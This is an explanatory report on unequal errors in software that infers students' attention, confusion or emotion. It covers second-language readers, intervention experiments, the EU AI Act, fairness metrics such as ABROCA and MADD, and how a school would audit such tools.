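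A detector can be wrong about students reading in a second language even when its labels are sound. People usually read more slowly in a second language and reread more often. Hutt and colleagues' mind-wandering detector relied most on the number of gaze points that WebGazer recorded on a page. Geller, Prystauka and colleagues report in *Language Without Borders* that WebGazer typically records around 30 points a second. If a student reads a page in 12 seconds in her first language and 18 seconds in her second, the count rises from 360 to 540 with no change in her attention. A detector trained on first-language readers might treat the extra points as a sign of staring.

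Activity logs have the same weakness. The Crystal Island detectors could use the number of articles a student had reread, and the camera-free detectors in Okur and colleagues' study used time spent on questions and the number of hints. In a log, a student who rereads an article to work out an unfamiliar word can look like one who has lost track of what it says.

Listening affects gaze too. Geller and colleagues recruited people online who spoke Spanish as a second language, played them single Spanish words and used their webcams to track which of several pictures they looked at. Some displays included a picture whose Spanish or English name began like the word they heard, such as *ciencia* (science) for *cielo* (sky), or "border" for *botas* (boots). Both kinds of picture drew the listeners' gaze.

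A glance at the wrong picture can therefore be part of understanding a word. Software that counts it as distraction would wrongly classify a bilingual student who is listening closely. The experiment did not test students in lessons or infer their attention. Such glances are brief, so they should have little effect on a program that rates ten seconds at a time, but they could matter more in a vocabulary exercise that scores each look.

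Hallmen and colleagues found that emotion models often label open-mouthed children "surprised", which is a particular concern in language lessons, where students repeat words aloud. The vowel in "see" also spreads the lips, which software could register as part of a smile, while the vowel in the French *tu* pushes them forward. A program could avoid some of these errors by ignoring the mouth whenever the microphone picks up the student's voice, but it would have to record her speech.

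Some software infers emotion from features of the voice such as pitch, loudness and speed. In Mandarin, pitch also distinguishes one word from another, so a rule learned from English speakers may not hold for Mandarin speakers. A student searching for a word in her second language may also pause in ways that sound like doubt about the subject. Elobaid generally found larger gaps between groups for sound than for images, though none of those tests involved emotion.

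Programs that convert speech to text before judging emotion add another source of error. If a speech recogniser transcribes "I can't follow this" as "I can follow this", the emotion model receives text with the opposite meaning. As an invented example, suppose the emotion model is right about 90% of correctly transcribed sentences and 50% of garbled ones. If the recogniser garbles 5% of sentences from students with a familiar accent and 20% from students with an unfamiliar one, the whole system is right 88% of the time for the first group and 82% for the second. An accent can therefore lower accuracy even if the emotion model treats the same text the same way for everyone.

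Comparing a student with her own usual behaviour would help the software judge slow reading and long pauses more accurately, provided it recorded that behaviour in the language of the lesson. If it recorded her usual behaviour in a mathematics course taught in her first language, it could misclassify her normal reading in an English-language history course as a loss of attention.

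## How a wrong reading becomes a disadvantage

The harm to a misread student depends on which mistake the software makes and what the school does with the result. For example, groups A and B might each have 100 students, 30 of them confused, and a learner-state predictor might work better for group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confused students | 30 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
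| Confused and flagged | 24 | 18 |
| Confused but missed | 6 | 12 |
| Not confused but flagged | 7 | 14 |
| All flagged students | 31 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 56% |

The software misses twice as many confused students in group B, and wrongly flags twice as many who are not confused. Group B has 6 fewer correct flags and 7 more false ones, so the software flags almost the same number of students in each group. Comparing flag rates is one of several formal tests of fairness, and a school that used only that test would find nothing wrong.

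### Four uses of the same flags

If a flag triggers a **hint**, the missed students lose the most, because they stay stuck. An unneeded hint wastes only the time it takes to read. Suppose a hint saves a confused student five minutes and wastes one minute for anyone else. Group A then gains 113 minutes and group B gains 76. Both groups do better than they would without the software, but group B falls behind group A. The 12 missed students are unlikely to complain, since they don't know the software should have helped them.

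A teacher has limited time to respond to **dashboard alerts**. If she can visit only ten of the 63 flagged students and picks them at random, she will reach on average 3.8 confused students from group A and 2.9 from group B. A short conversation is often enough to correct a false alarm, but nothing prompts her to check on a confused student the software missed. Among unflagged students, 18% in group B are confused, compared with 9% in group A. If she assumes that unflagged students are fine, the confused ones may be worse off than if she had walked round the room.

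For a **participation grade**, suppose the flags mean "inattentive" instead of "confused", with the same numbers, and each flag costs one mark. A false alarm now takes a mark from an attentive student, while a miss spares an inattentive student a deduction. Over 20 lessons, students who always pay attention lose an average of 2 marks in group A and 4 in group B. Average grades would not reveal this difference, because the average deduction per lesson across all students is 0.31 marks in group A and 0.32 in group B. If the errors come from something lasting, such as a drooping eyelid, the same 14 students in group B could lose all 20 marks while the other 56 attentive students lose none.

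In a **misconduct review**, false alarms are more harmful still, and also more common relative to correct flags, because few students cheat. Suppose each group has 1,000 students, 20 of whom cheat, and the hit and false alarm rates stay the same:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating students flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Honest students flagged | 98 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 6% |

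The flag rates are no longer similar, because honest students now account for most of the flags. A careful reviewer could clear these students, but ProctorU and the University of Iowa found that few instructors review such flags. A review that clears a student can still harm them. An article carried by Study International argues that questioning a student over a baseless suspicion can itself be unfair and traumatic.

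### When errors repeat

In group B, a student who is never confused can expect about four false alerts in 20 lessons, compared with two in group A. A teacher who sees only the running total may conclude that the student finds the subject hard and give her easier work. Or the teacher may notice that nearly half of the alerts about group B are wrong and start ignoring them all, including the correct ones.

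These effects of attention software appear to have been argued for but not yet measured. The Louisville proctoring study did not record what instructors did with the reports, and in the experiments described below, the software responded directly to the student. Psychologists have studied the effects of teachers' expectations more generally since the 1960s by giving teachers misleading information about pupils, but they still dispute how large the effects are.

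Errors can also affect later training data. Suppose a teacher speaks only to flagged students, and the vendor retrains its model on the cases of confusion she confirms. Her records show 24 confused students in group A and 18 in group B, although 30 students in each group were confused. If the model can distinguish the groups, it may learn that confusion is rarer in group B and give those students lower scores. It would then miss more confused students in group B, and the next records would show even fewer. The vendor could prevent this by also collecting labels from a random sample of unflagged students.

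This loop is a prediction from the arithmetic. The intervention experiments cannot test it because their detectors were not trained on data from the students who used them.

### Experiments that responded to mind wandering

When the software misses a student who needs help, how much the student loses depends on how useful that help would have been. Two teams have used dedicated eye trackers to measure how useful such help is when students' minds wander.

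#### Questions for readers whose minds wander

Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, had university students read 57 screens of text about soap bubbles from a book published in 1895. The researchers chose the text partly because it was likely to make minds wander. At the end of each of the text's 15 sections, the software averaged its estimates of the probability that the reader's mind had wandered. It never intervened when the average was below 0.3 and always did when it was above 0.66. Between those values, the probability of intervening equaled the average, so an average of 0.4 gave a 40% chance.

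An intervention asked the reader to explain an idea from the section in her own words. A program compared her answer with model answers and usually sent her back to reread the section if the match was poor. Each reader had a partner in the control group, who got the same questions at the same points whether or not their own mind was wandering. The experiment therefore tested whether the timing of the questions mattered, not whether asking them was better than asking none.

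The researchers analysed 35 pairs, with about five interventions per person. Across all the material, test scores did not differ significantly between the groups, either immediately or a week later. The researchers then left out the 19% of test questions about material that came before each pair's first intervention, since up to that point both partners had simply been reading:

| Share of test questions answered correctly | Intervention | Control |
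|---|---|---|
| Facts, immediately | 71% | 73% |
| Inferences, immediately | 48% | 47% |
| Facts, one week later | 58% | 52% |
| Inferences, one week later | 45% | 39% |

Both differences after a week were significant (p = 0.031 and 0.040), with small to medium effects of 0.35 and 0.31 standard deviations. Leaving out the earlier material is reasonable, but two p-values just below 0.05 among eight comparisons are modest evidence, and the study used only one text.

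The control readers also resemble students for whom a detector works no better than chance. They got as many questions as their partners, but at moments unrelated to their own attention. If the result holds, this bad timing lowered their scores a week later by about 6 percentage points. A school that checked only whether every group got the same number of interventions would miss this effect.

#### A biology tutor in real classrooms

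In *Breaking out of the Lab*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues tested a similar idea in biology lessons at a public high school in the American Midwest. Students used Guru, a program with a talking animated tutor, and an eye tracker that cost about $100. When the detector indicated that a student's mind was wandering, the tutor repeated its last point or asked a question about it, sometimes using the student's first name.

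In the first study, with 103 students, the average predicted likelihood of mind wandering fell from 0.60 in the ten seconds before an intervention to 0.10 in the ten seconds after. This is weak evidence that the interventions worked, because high scores triggered them and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. The study also had no usable comparison group, and the detector that triggered the interventions also measured their success.

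The second study was stronger. The researchers randomly assigned 184 students to three conditions: 107 got interventions based on their own gaze, 41 got interventions at times unrelated to their gaze, and 36 got none. Scores immediately after the lessons did not differ significantly. Three weeks later, students filled in the gaps in a summary of each topic. Students in the gaze-based group who had known little beforehand remembered more than both control groups, but only for sessions in which they had received exactly one intervention.

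That benefit is less certain than random assignment would normally make it. When analyzing learning, the researchers left out the 155 sessions (of 327) in which the gaze-based software never intervened, then grouped the rest by number of interventions. That number depended on each student's gaze, so the students with exactly one intervention may have differed from the controls in other ways, such as their interest in biology.

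Poor detection can also leave students without help. In the first study, 46 of the 103 sessions had no interventions. The researchers suspect that the detector, trained on students taking their first biology course, missed lapses in attention among the study's participants, who were more advanced.

Missing gaze data may have contributed. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues had earlier tested the detector live on 39 students, in *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*. Its F1 score was 0.40, compared with 0.59 on recorded data. The researchers attribute the drop to how the live software handled missing data. Students whose eyes the tracker often loses may therefore get less accurate readings, but the team did not test this.

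Neither intervention experiment reports results by race, gender or disability. Only one of the 69 people who answered Mills and colleagues' demographic questions was African American. In the classroom study, students who knew least about the topic gained most, so missed lapses in attention may matter most for students who are already behind.

### Actions that fail softly

Hutt and colleagues expected their detector to make mistakes, so they designed "fail-soft" interventions, which should do little harm when the software is wrong. If a student was already paying attention, she only heard a point twice or answered an extra question. The tutor waited until it had finished speaking, did not interrupt a student who was typing, and left at least 90 seconds between interventions. Mills and colleagues replaced "That's incorrect" with "Not quite!" because their scoring program sometimes marked down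 good answers.

An earlier tutor, GazeTutor, was designed less carefully. According to Hutt and colleagues, it treated five seconds without a valid gaze reading as inattention and responded with phrases such as "Please pay attention". But a student might have closed her eyes to concentrate on the tutor's words, or the tracker might have failed to detect her eyes. In the second case, she would be reprimanded for a sensor failure, which would probably happen more often to students with nystagmus or reflective glasses.

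The classroom study provides some evidence that the gentler approach works. Students' reported interest, sense of competence and feelings of pressure did not differ significantly across the three conditions. But these are averages, and the study does not report separately on students who received mostly mistaken interventions.

The time lost to repeated interventions can also add up. If interventions are 90 seconds apart, a 15-minute session has room for about ten. If each takes 20 seconds, a student whom the software constantly misreads could lose more than three minutes. A record of the interventions can harm the student later if a teacher treats a high count as evidence of a poor attitude. Deleting the record at the end of the session would prevent that.

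Fail-soft design also does not help students the software misses. In the example at the start, making the hint gentler helps the 14 students in group B who got it without needing it, but not the 12 who needed it and never got it. A help button or regular questions for everyone would reach some of them. Mills and colleagues cite an experiment in which occasional quizzes during video lectures cut mind wandering from about 40% to 20%. Quizzes at fixed points need no detector, so students get them regardless of how their faces or eyes appear on camera.

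### What EU law prohibits and permits

The European Union's AI Act regulates this software based on both what it infers and what a school does with the result. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. It covers organisations that use such systems as well as companies that sell them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

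The reasons for the ban closely match the evidence on emotion software. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quotes the concern in the Act that emotional expression varies across cultures, across situations and even within one person. It also cites the risk of discrimination and students' vulnerable position.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as the face, voice or body movements. It does not cover software that infers emotion from written text, and by the same reasoning should not cover a detector that uses only hints and wrong answers. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions. Software may also detect a smile or a turned head, as long as it does not use them to infer an emotion.

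The exceptions are also narrow. According to the same analysis, the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or well-being, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing fraud. A university therefore could not use the safety exception to justify reading students' emotions during exams to prevent cheating.

#### Attention and eye tracking

Attention is harder to classify because it is not obviously an emotion. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of the banned practice. EPALE, the Commission's platform for adult learning, describes the ban more narrowly, as covering software that assesses attention and motivation by recognising emotions. A webcam program that judges attention from facial expressions is banned under either description.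 A mind-wandering detector that uses only gaze is banned under the first, but less clearly under the second.

EPALE says that online exams can use eye tracking to check for unauthorised material if it does not infer emotions, but that exam software must not detect anxiety or emotional arousal. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban applies when a test-monitoring system reads emotions only as a secondary function.

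Lawyers also disagree about software that infers an intention to cheat. The commentary *Teaching without emotions* argues that the ban should cover it, and the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as including intentions. But the ban's text mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

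#### High-risk systems

Some software that the ban doesn't cover still counts as "high-risk", so it is subject to extra duties. Annex III of the Act, reproduced by Media & Learning (2026), lists four such uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

In examples on the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a learning assistant is high-risk if a teacher uses its reports to help decide grades. A companion program that adapts lessons for neurodivergent students is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output for grading or assessment. So a log-based detector that only triggers hints would probably avoid these duties, but one that feeds into a participation grade probably would not.

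Most exam proctoring is high-risk, but the page describes two exemptions that matter for students whom cameras misread. One covers identity checks, on the grounds that a human proctor decides whether the student may continue. That reasoning would not apply to a product that refuses entry on its own when it cannot find a face. The other covers a proctor who notices a student repeatedly looking away from the screen, then uses AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. If the student has nystagmus or tics, the proctor could wrongly suspect them and the software could make the same mistake.

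The duties for high-risk systems include checking training data for possible bias. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must also state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. That would give schools some of the figures that vendors rarely publish. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these duties, until 2 December 2027 for this kind of use.

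Among the four uses above, the rules are not strictest where a mistake does the most harm. An EU school may use gaze tracking to look for cheating, where a false alarm can lead to a disciplinary hearing, but it may not use a webcam to detect confusion and offer a hint, even though a wrong hint does little harm. Until December 2027, a student whom proctoring software misreads will have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law, as Robin Pocornie did when she brought a discrimination complaint in the Netherlands.

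## Measures of difference between groups

A detector can have the same AUC for girls and boys and still miss confused girls more often than confused boys at the threshold a school uses. Researchers measure differences between groups in several ways, and one measure can be zero while another is large. In the formulas below, A and B are two groups of students.

### Hit rates, false alarm rates and equalised odds

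The simplest measures compare errors at the threshold in use:

hit rate gap = hit rate in A − hit rate in B

false alarm gap = false alarm rate in A − false alarm rate in B

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines "equalised odds" as equal hit rates and equal false-alarm rates across groups. Its weaker standard, "equal opportunity", requires only equal hit rates. A perfect detector of confusion meets both standards, but it fails a test of equal flag rates if a larger share of students is confused in one group than in another.

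These gaps show which group has more missed students and which has more false alarms, but only at one threshold. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) studied a model that predicted dropout in an online business course. The model met equalised odds for men and women at only four points. If a school changes the threshold, it needs to measure the gaps again.

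A developer can also equalise error rates by making the software less accurate for one group. Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts a finished detector's output separately for each group, partly at random if necessary. In the earlier example, the hit and false alarm rates were 80% and 10% in group A and 60% and 20% in group B. Randomly cancelling two in seven of group A's flags and flagging one in seven of its unflagged students would give both groups rates of 60% and 20%, but would not help anyone in group B. Hardt and colleagues argue that such losses give whoever runs the system a reason to improve its accuracy for the worse-served group.

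### Calibration

A score is calibrated in a group if it matches how often the state occurs:

share of students with score s who are in the state = s

About 70% of students who score 0.7 for confusion, for example, should actually be confused, in both group A and group B. If the figure is 70% in A but 50% in B, a teacher who treats equal scores equally will make more unnecessary visits to students in B.

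A calibrated score can still be useless. If 30% of the students in group B are confused, a program that gives everyone in B a score of 0.3 is calibrated for that group. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag none of the confused students.

#### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a confusion detector has the same hit rate (80%) and false alarm rate (10%) in two classes of 100 students, but confusion is more common in the morning class.

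| | Morning class | Evening class |
|---|---|---|
| Confused students | 30 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 8 |
| False flags | 7 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in the evening class. To raise the share of that class's flags that are correct to 77% without changing the hit rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to under 3%. The two classes would then have unequal false alarm rates.

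Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this conflict for scores. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the confused students and y the average score of the others. Then:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

If confused students average 0.6 in both classes, the others must average 0.17 in the morning class and 0.04 in the evening class. Both averages can be the same in the two classes only if the base rates of confusion are equal or prediction is perfect, with every confused student scoring 1 and every other student scoring 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximately meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

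Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error, such as missed cases, across groups. But a classifier that meets both conditions is no better than an existing classifier with some of its predictions randomised.

#### Offering help and accusing a student

When software gives hints automatically, the students it misses lose the most, so equal hit rates are the priority. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) likewise recommends equal opportunity when missed cases are a greater worry than false alarms. Calibration matters more when a teacher uses the scores to choose which students to visit.

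For accusations of cheating, the priority should be a false alarm rate that is very low and equal across groups. Calibration does not protect honest students equally because, by the formula above, if cheating students average the same score in both groups, honest students must average a higher score in the group with more recorded cheating.

Those records may themselves be biased, for example if invigilators watched some students more closely than others. As *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out, neither calibration nor equalised odds prevents a classifier from preserving such a bias.

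A reviewer still needs to know what share of flags is correct in each group.

### The AUC gap and ABROCA

The AUC gap is the AUC in group A minus the AUC in group B. It requires no threshold, but it can hide differences that cancel out. Suppose a detector ranks a few students from the highest confusion score to the lowest:

- **Group A:** confused, not confused, confused, not confused.
- **Group B:** three confused students, two who are not confused, then one who is.

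| False alarm rate | Hit rate in A | Hit rate in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points in favour of B |
| Above 50% | 100% | 75% | 25 points in favour of A |

Each row covers half of the horizontal axis of the ROC plot. The AUC is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in group A and also 0.75 in group B. The AUC gap is zero, although the detector works better for B at low false alarm rates and better for A at high ones.

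Gardner and colleagues proposed ABROCA to detect such differences. It is the total area between the two ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(f) − ROC_B(f)| df, for f from 0 to 1

Here ROC_A(f) is the hit rate in group A at a false alarm rate of f. In the example, ABROCA is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. The number does not show which group is worse off, or at which false alarm rates, so an auditor also needs to look at the curves. Gardner and colleagues note that the calculation is easy to restrict to the range a school might use.

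Both measures miss differences in the scale of the scores. Suppose confused students score 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while students who are not confused score 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. The ranking within each group is perfect, so both AUCs are 1 and ABROCA is zero. Yet a threshold of 0.6 flags everyone in A and nobody in B. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes a measure called xAUC for this problem. It compares how often confused students in each group score below students in the other group who are not confused. Here, every confused student in B scores below every student in A who is not confused.

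A low ABROCA, like a small gap on other measures, can come from a poor model. Gardner and colleagues tested five dropout models on 44 online courses, inferring students' gender from their names. The model with the lowest average ABROCA (0.018) had an average AUC of only 0.558, little better than guessing. The most accurate model had an AUC of 0.715 and the second-lowest ABROCA, 0.028. Higher accuracy therefore did not always mean a larger difference in performance between men and women.

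#### Why small samples inflate ABROCA

Suppose a detector works equally well for girls and boys. By chance, the AUC might be 0.03 higher for girls in one test and 0.03 higher for boys in the next. These gaps average to zero, but ABROCA is at least 0.03 both times because it counts every difference as positive.

In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated tests in which two groups of equal size both had a true AUC of 0.8. Half of all cases were positive.

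| Cases in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 cases, 97.5% of the simulated ABROCA values were above about 0.03. Chance produced even higher values when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was much rarer. Such imbalances are common in studies of minority students and of states such as confusion.

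Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a test that allows for this:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among the test cases and calculate it again, many times.
3. Find the share of shuffled values that are larger than the real one. This share is the p-value.

The test often misses real differences. In simulations with 1,000 cases, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true AUC gap was at least 0.1. A gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases. When 90% of cases came from one group or had the same outcome, even a gap of 0.1 was hard to detect with 2,000 cases. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore poor evidence that a detector treats groups equally.

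These figures assume independent cases. If the data contain many readings from each student, an auditor should keep each student's readings together when shuffling. The problem also affects measures other than ABROCA. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) found in *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups* that estimates of group bias vary widely when groups are small, and they recommend using at least two measures.

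### Reducing a gender gap in a museum

*What's Fair is Fair*, a 2021 study by Acosta, Henderson and colleagues, used ABROCA to look for gender bias in models of visual attention. The researchers recorded 116 visitors aged 10 to 11, from three schools, at a touchscreen exhibit about environmental sustainability. They excluded children with missing data, which left 65 for the models.

An eye tracker measured the share of time each child spent looking at the exhibit's scientific text and pictures. The researchers labelled children above the median of 3.1% as "high" attention and the rest as "low". The models then predicted this label from facial movements, posture or both.

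The most accurate model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), used both kinds of data. The researchers tried two ways to reduce its gender gap. The first, reweighing, gives more weight in training to combinations of gender and label that are rarer than expected. For example, if half the children are girls and half have high attention, we would expect 25% to be girls with high attention. If only 20% are, each of them gets a weight of 25 / 20 = 1.25. The second, learned fair representations, recodes the data to hide gender while keeping as much other information as possible.

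| Random forest using face and posture | ABROCA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.832 |
| Reweighing | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.050 | 0.777 |

Reweighing reduced ABROCA by 84% and the AUC by 0.044. Across all 12 combinations of algorithm and data, however, it lowered ABROCA in four, raised it in four and left it unchanged in four. Learned fair representations lowered it in eight and raised it in four. One of the lowest ABROCA values in the study, 0.002, came from a posture model with an AUC of 0.530, which could barely distinguish high from low attention.

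Acosta and colleagues' sample of 65 children is too small to show that the original gap was real or that reweighing fixed it. In Borchers and Baker's simulation, a detector with no bias typically had an ABROCA of 0.08 even with 100 test cases. Acosta and colleagues published their values without margins of error. They also describe ABROCA as the absolute difference between two AUCs. If they calculated it that way, differences between crossing curves would have cancelled out.

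### MADD

Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, introduced the Model Absolute Density Distance in 2023. To calculate it, an auditor divides the range of scores into equal bins, finds the share of each group in each bin, and adds up the differences:

MADD = Σ |share of A in bin k − share of B in bin k|

| Score | Share of A | Share of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
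| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **MADD** | | | **0.8** |

A value of 0 means the groups have identical distributions across the bins, and 2 means they share no bins. MADD can detect the difference in scale that ABROCA misses. MADD with ten bins would be 2 in the example where a threshold of 0.6 flagged everyone in A and nobody in B.

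MADD does not use the labels, so it cannot show whether the scores are right. Suppose 30% of students in a morning class and 10% in an evening class are confused, and a perfect detector gives confused students a score of 1 and everyone else 0. MADD between the two classes is |0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.4. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) describes MADD as capturing "the severity of discrimination", which is too strong because MADD can be well above zero when the detector makes no errors.

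Ignoring the labels is useful when they may be biased. In the earlier example of raters who mistook concentration for frustration in one group, the model looked perfect for both groups when judged by those raters' labels. But it flagged 20% of one group and 36% of the other, a MADD of 0.32. That would alert an auditor to a difference, but it would not show whether the raters were biased or the students really were more frustrated. A follow-up paper by Verger's team, *Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*, recommends MADD when labels are not trustworthy and error-based measures when a difference between the groups' distributions is acceptable.

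The result also depends on the number of bins. Fewer than ten bins gave inaccurate results in the team's simulations, so their software searches for a range of bin widths over which MADD is stable. With about 400 simulated students and two very different distributions, the error was only about 0.08.

Chance matters more when the groups are alike, because MADD, like ABROCA, counts every difference as positive. If two groups have the same true distribution, spread evenly over ten bins, MADD will average about 0.48 with 50 students in each group and about 0.11 with 1,000. Shuffling the group labels, as in Borchers's test, would show how much of a measured value chance could explain.

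### Errors in continuous attention scores

Hit rates and ROC curves require yes-or-no labels. For software that rates attention from 1 to 5, an auditor can calculate the average size of the error in each group and report the largest:

worst-group error = the highest group average of |predicted score − labelled score|

This measure would count against Fragkiadakis and colleagues' smartwatch model, despite its small age gap.

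The worst-group error does not show whether scores are too high or too low. If software rates every student in group A 0.3 points too high and every student in group B 0.3 points too low, the average absolute error is 0.3 points in both groups, but two equally attentive students, one from each group, receive scores 0.6 points apart. An auditor can detect this by also averaging the errors with their signs, which gives +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B.

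## Carrying out an audit in a school or university

An audit tests a learner-state predictor on the school's own students, with its own cameras and in its own rooms. It takes volunteers, time and some statistics, but most of it needs no access to the vendor's model. A workable order is:

1. **State the decision.** Write down what happens when the software flags a student, who acts on the flag, and what happens when there is no reading. In the EU, check first whether the law bans the use, because a good audit result would not make it lawful.
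2. **Set limits.** Before anyone sees results, agree on the lowest acceptable coverage and hit rate, the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and the largest acceptable gaps between groups.
3. **Choose the groups** to compare.
4. **Obtain consent** from students, and from the parents of younger ones.
5. **Collect independent labels** of what students were feeling or attending to.
6. **Record coverage** for each group.
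7. **Test each stage**, from finding the face to acting on the result.
8. **Compare errors by group**, with a margin of uncertainty for every figure.
9. **Decide**, using the limits from step 2, and **retest** after every update.

### Choosing the groups

Official categories can miss differences that matter in a particular school, so Nasiar and colleagues let students describe themselves. They asked middle-school students in a small city in the north-eastern United States to answer "Who am I?" twenty times, then sorted the answers into groups. Some groups resembled census categories, but others, such as students who called themselves good at maths, did not. Observers recorded the students' emotional states as they used MATHia, a mathematics program, and the researchers trained detectors on its activity logs. The analysis covered 95 students.

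| Group | Students | AUC for confusion | MADD for confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 13 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Girls | 21 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| West African students | 18 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Students who gave another race or nationality | not stated | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The researchers counted either an AUC gap of 0.1 or more or a MADD above 1 as bias. The confusion detector was biased against girls and West African students by the AUC limit, but not against anyone by the MADD limit. A MADD limit of 1 is very loose, because software could flag 20% of one group and 70% of another without exceeding it.

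The groups are too small to show whether the gaps are real. Observers recorded confusion only 109 times among the 163 students they watched. At that average, 13 boys would supply about nine observations of confusion. A standard approximation then gives the 0.10 gap between boys and girls an uncertainty range of about −0.16 to 0.36, even if every observation were independent. The groups may be even smaller, because the published sizes for gender alone add up to 183 students, nearly twice the number analysed. Nasiar and colleagues treat the gaps as reasons to test larger samples.

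They also conclude that the detectors' performance varied more with how students saw themselves as learners than with gender or race. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because learner identity had four groups, two of them with only ten students, which meant more pairs to compare and more room for chance differences. Across all categories, 16 of the 56 AUC comparisons reached the 0.1 limit.

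Most students never mentioned their gender or race when answering an open question, so it cannot replace an optional direct one. A school could use the open question to find groups it had not thought of, then ask everyone about a short list of groups.

An audit also needs to check combined groups, such as women with darker skin. At Louisville, the proctoring software flagged these women far more than other women, and comparing all women with all men would have hidden this. But combining categories shrinks groups quickly. In a school of 600 where 20% of students are Black, half of those are girls and 10% of those girls have ADHD, only six students are Black girls with ADHD. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for such audits, lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of characteristics to combine. A school that sets a minimum should still list the groups it could not assess. Nasiar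 and colleagues left out nine Caribbean students because their minimum was ten, and a reader who saw only the results table would not know about them.

**Students' own reports of their ethnicity are better than a program's guesses.** Researchers often have to use guesses because public collections of faces rarely include people's own descriptions, but a school can ask its students. Random mistakes in the guesses make real gaps look smaller. Suppose the software finds faces 95% of the time in one group and 75% in another of equal size, and the guessing program assigns a fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates would be 91% and 79%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. A program that guesses ethnicity from the video also cannot classify a student whose face it never finds, so the worst failures would not be counted in any group.

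### Consent, privacy and labels

An audit for bias needs information that many students would rather keep private, such as their race or disability. Choi and colleagues warn that collecting more data from marginalised groups can increase surveillance of them, and that some communities have good historical reasons to distrust the institutions that ask for it. Students from these groups may decline to take part, and the audit will then describe only the students who were comfortable with a camera. Reporting how many students in each group were invited and how many took part at least lets readers see who is missing.

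Several precautions lower the cost:

- Test volunteers in a few sessions instead of recording everyone for a term, and make sure that refusing costs nothing.
- Keep the answers about race or disability apart from the recordings, linked only by a code that teachers and the vendor do not hold.
- Delete the video once the labels and checks are complete, unless students separately agree to its use in retests.
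- Publish no figures for groups so small that classmates could identify someone. Nasiar and colleagues disguised the nationalities in their paper to protect the school district's identity.

Some of the processing can also stay on the student's device. *Safeguarding Privacy* (Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its own student's video and a server combines the models without receiving the video. An audit could similarly have each device send only counts of hits, misses, false alarms and gaps. The audit would still need to know each student's group, so this reduces the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

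The labels should come from people who cannot see the software's output and do not work for the vendor. For mind wandering, auditors should ask students at random moments whether their minds were wandering. For confusion or frustration, trained observers and students' own reports are both useful because their mistakes differ. The labels should include moments the software did not flag, because otherwise auditors cannot count the students it missed.

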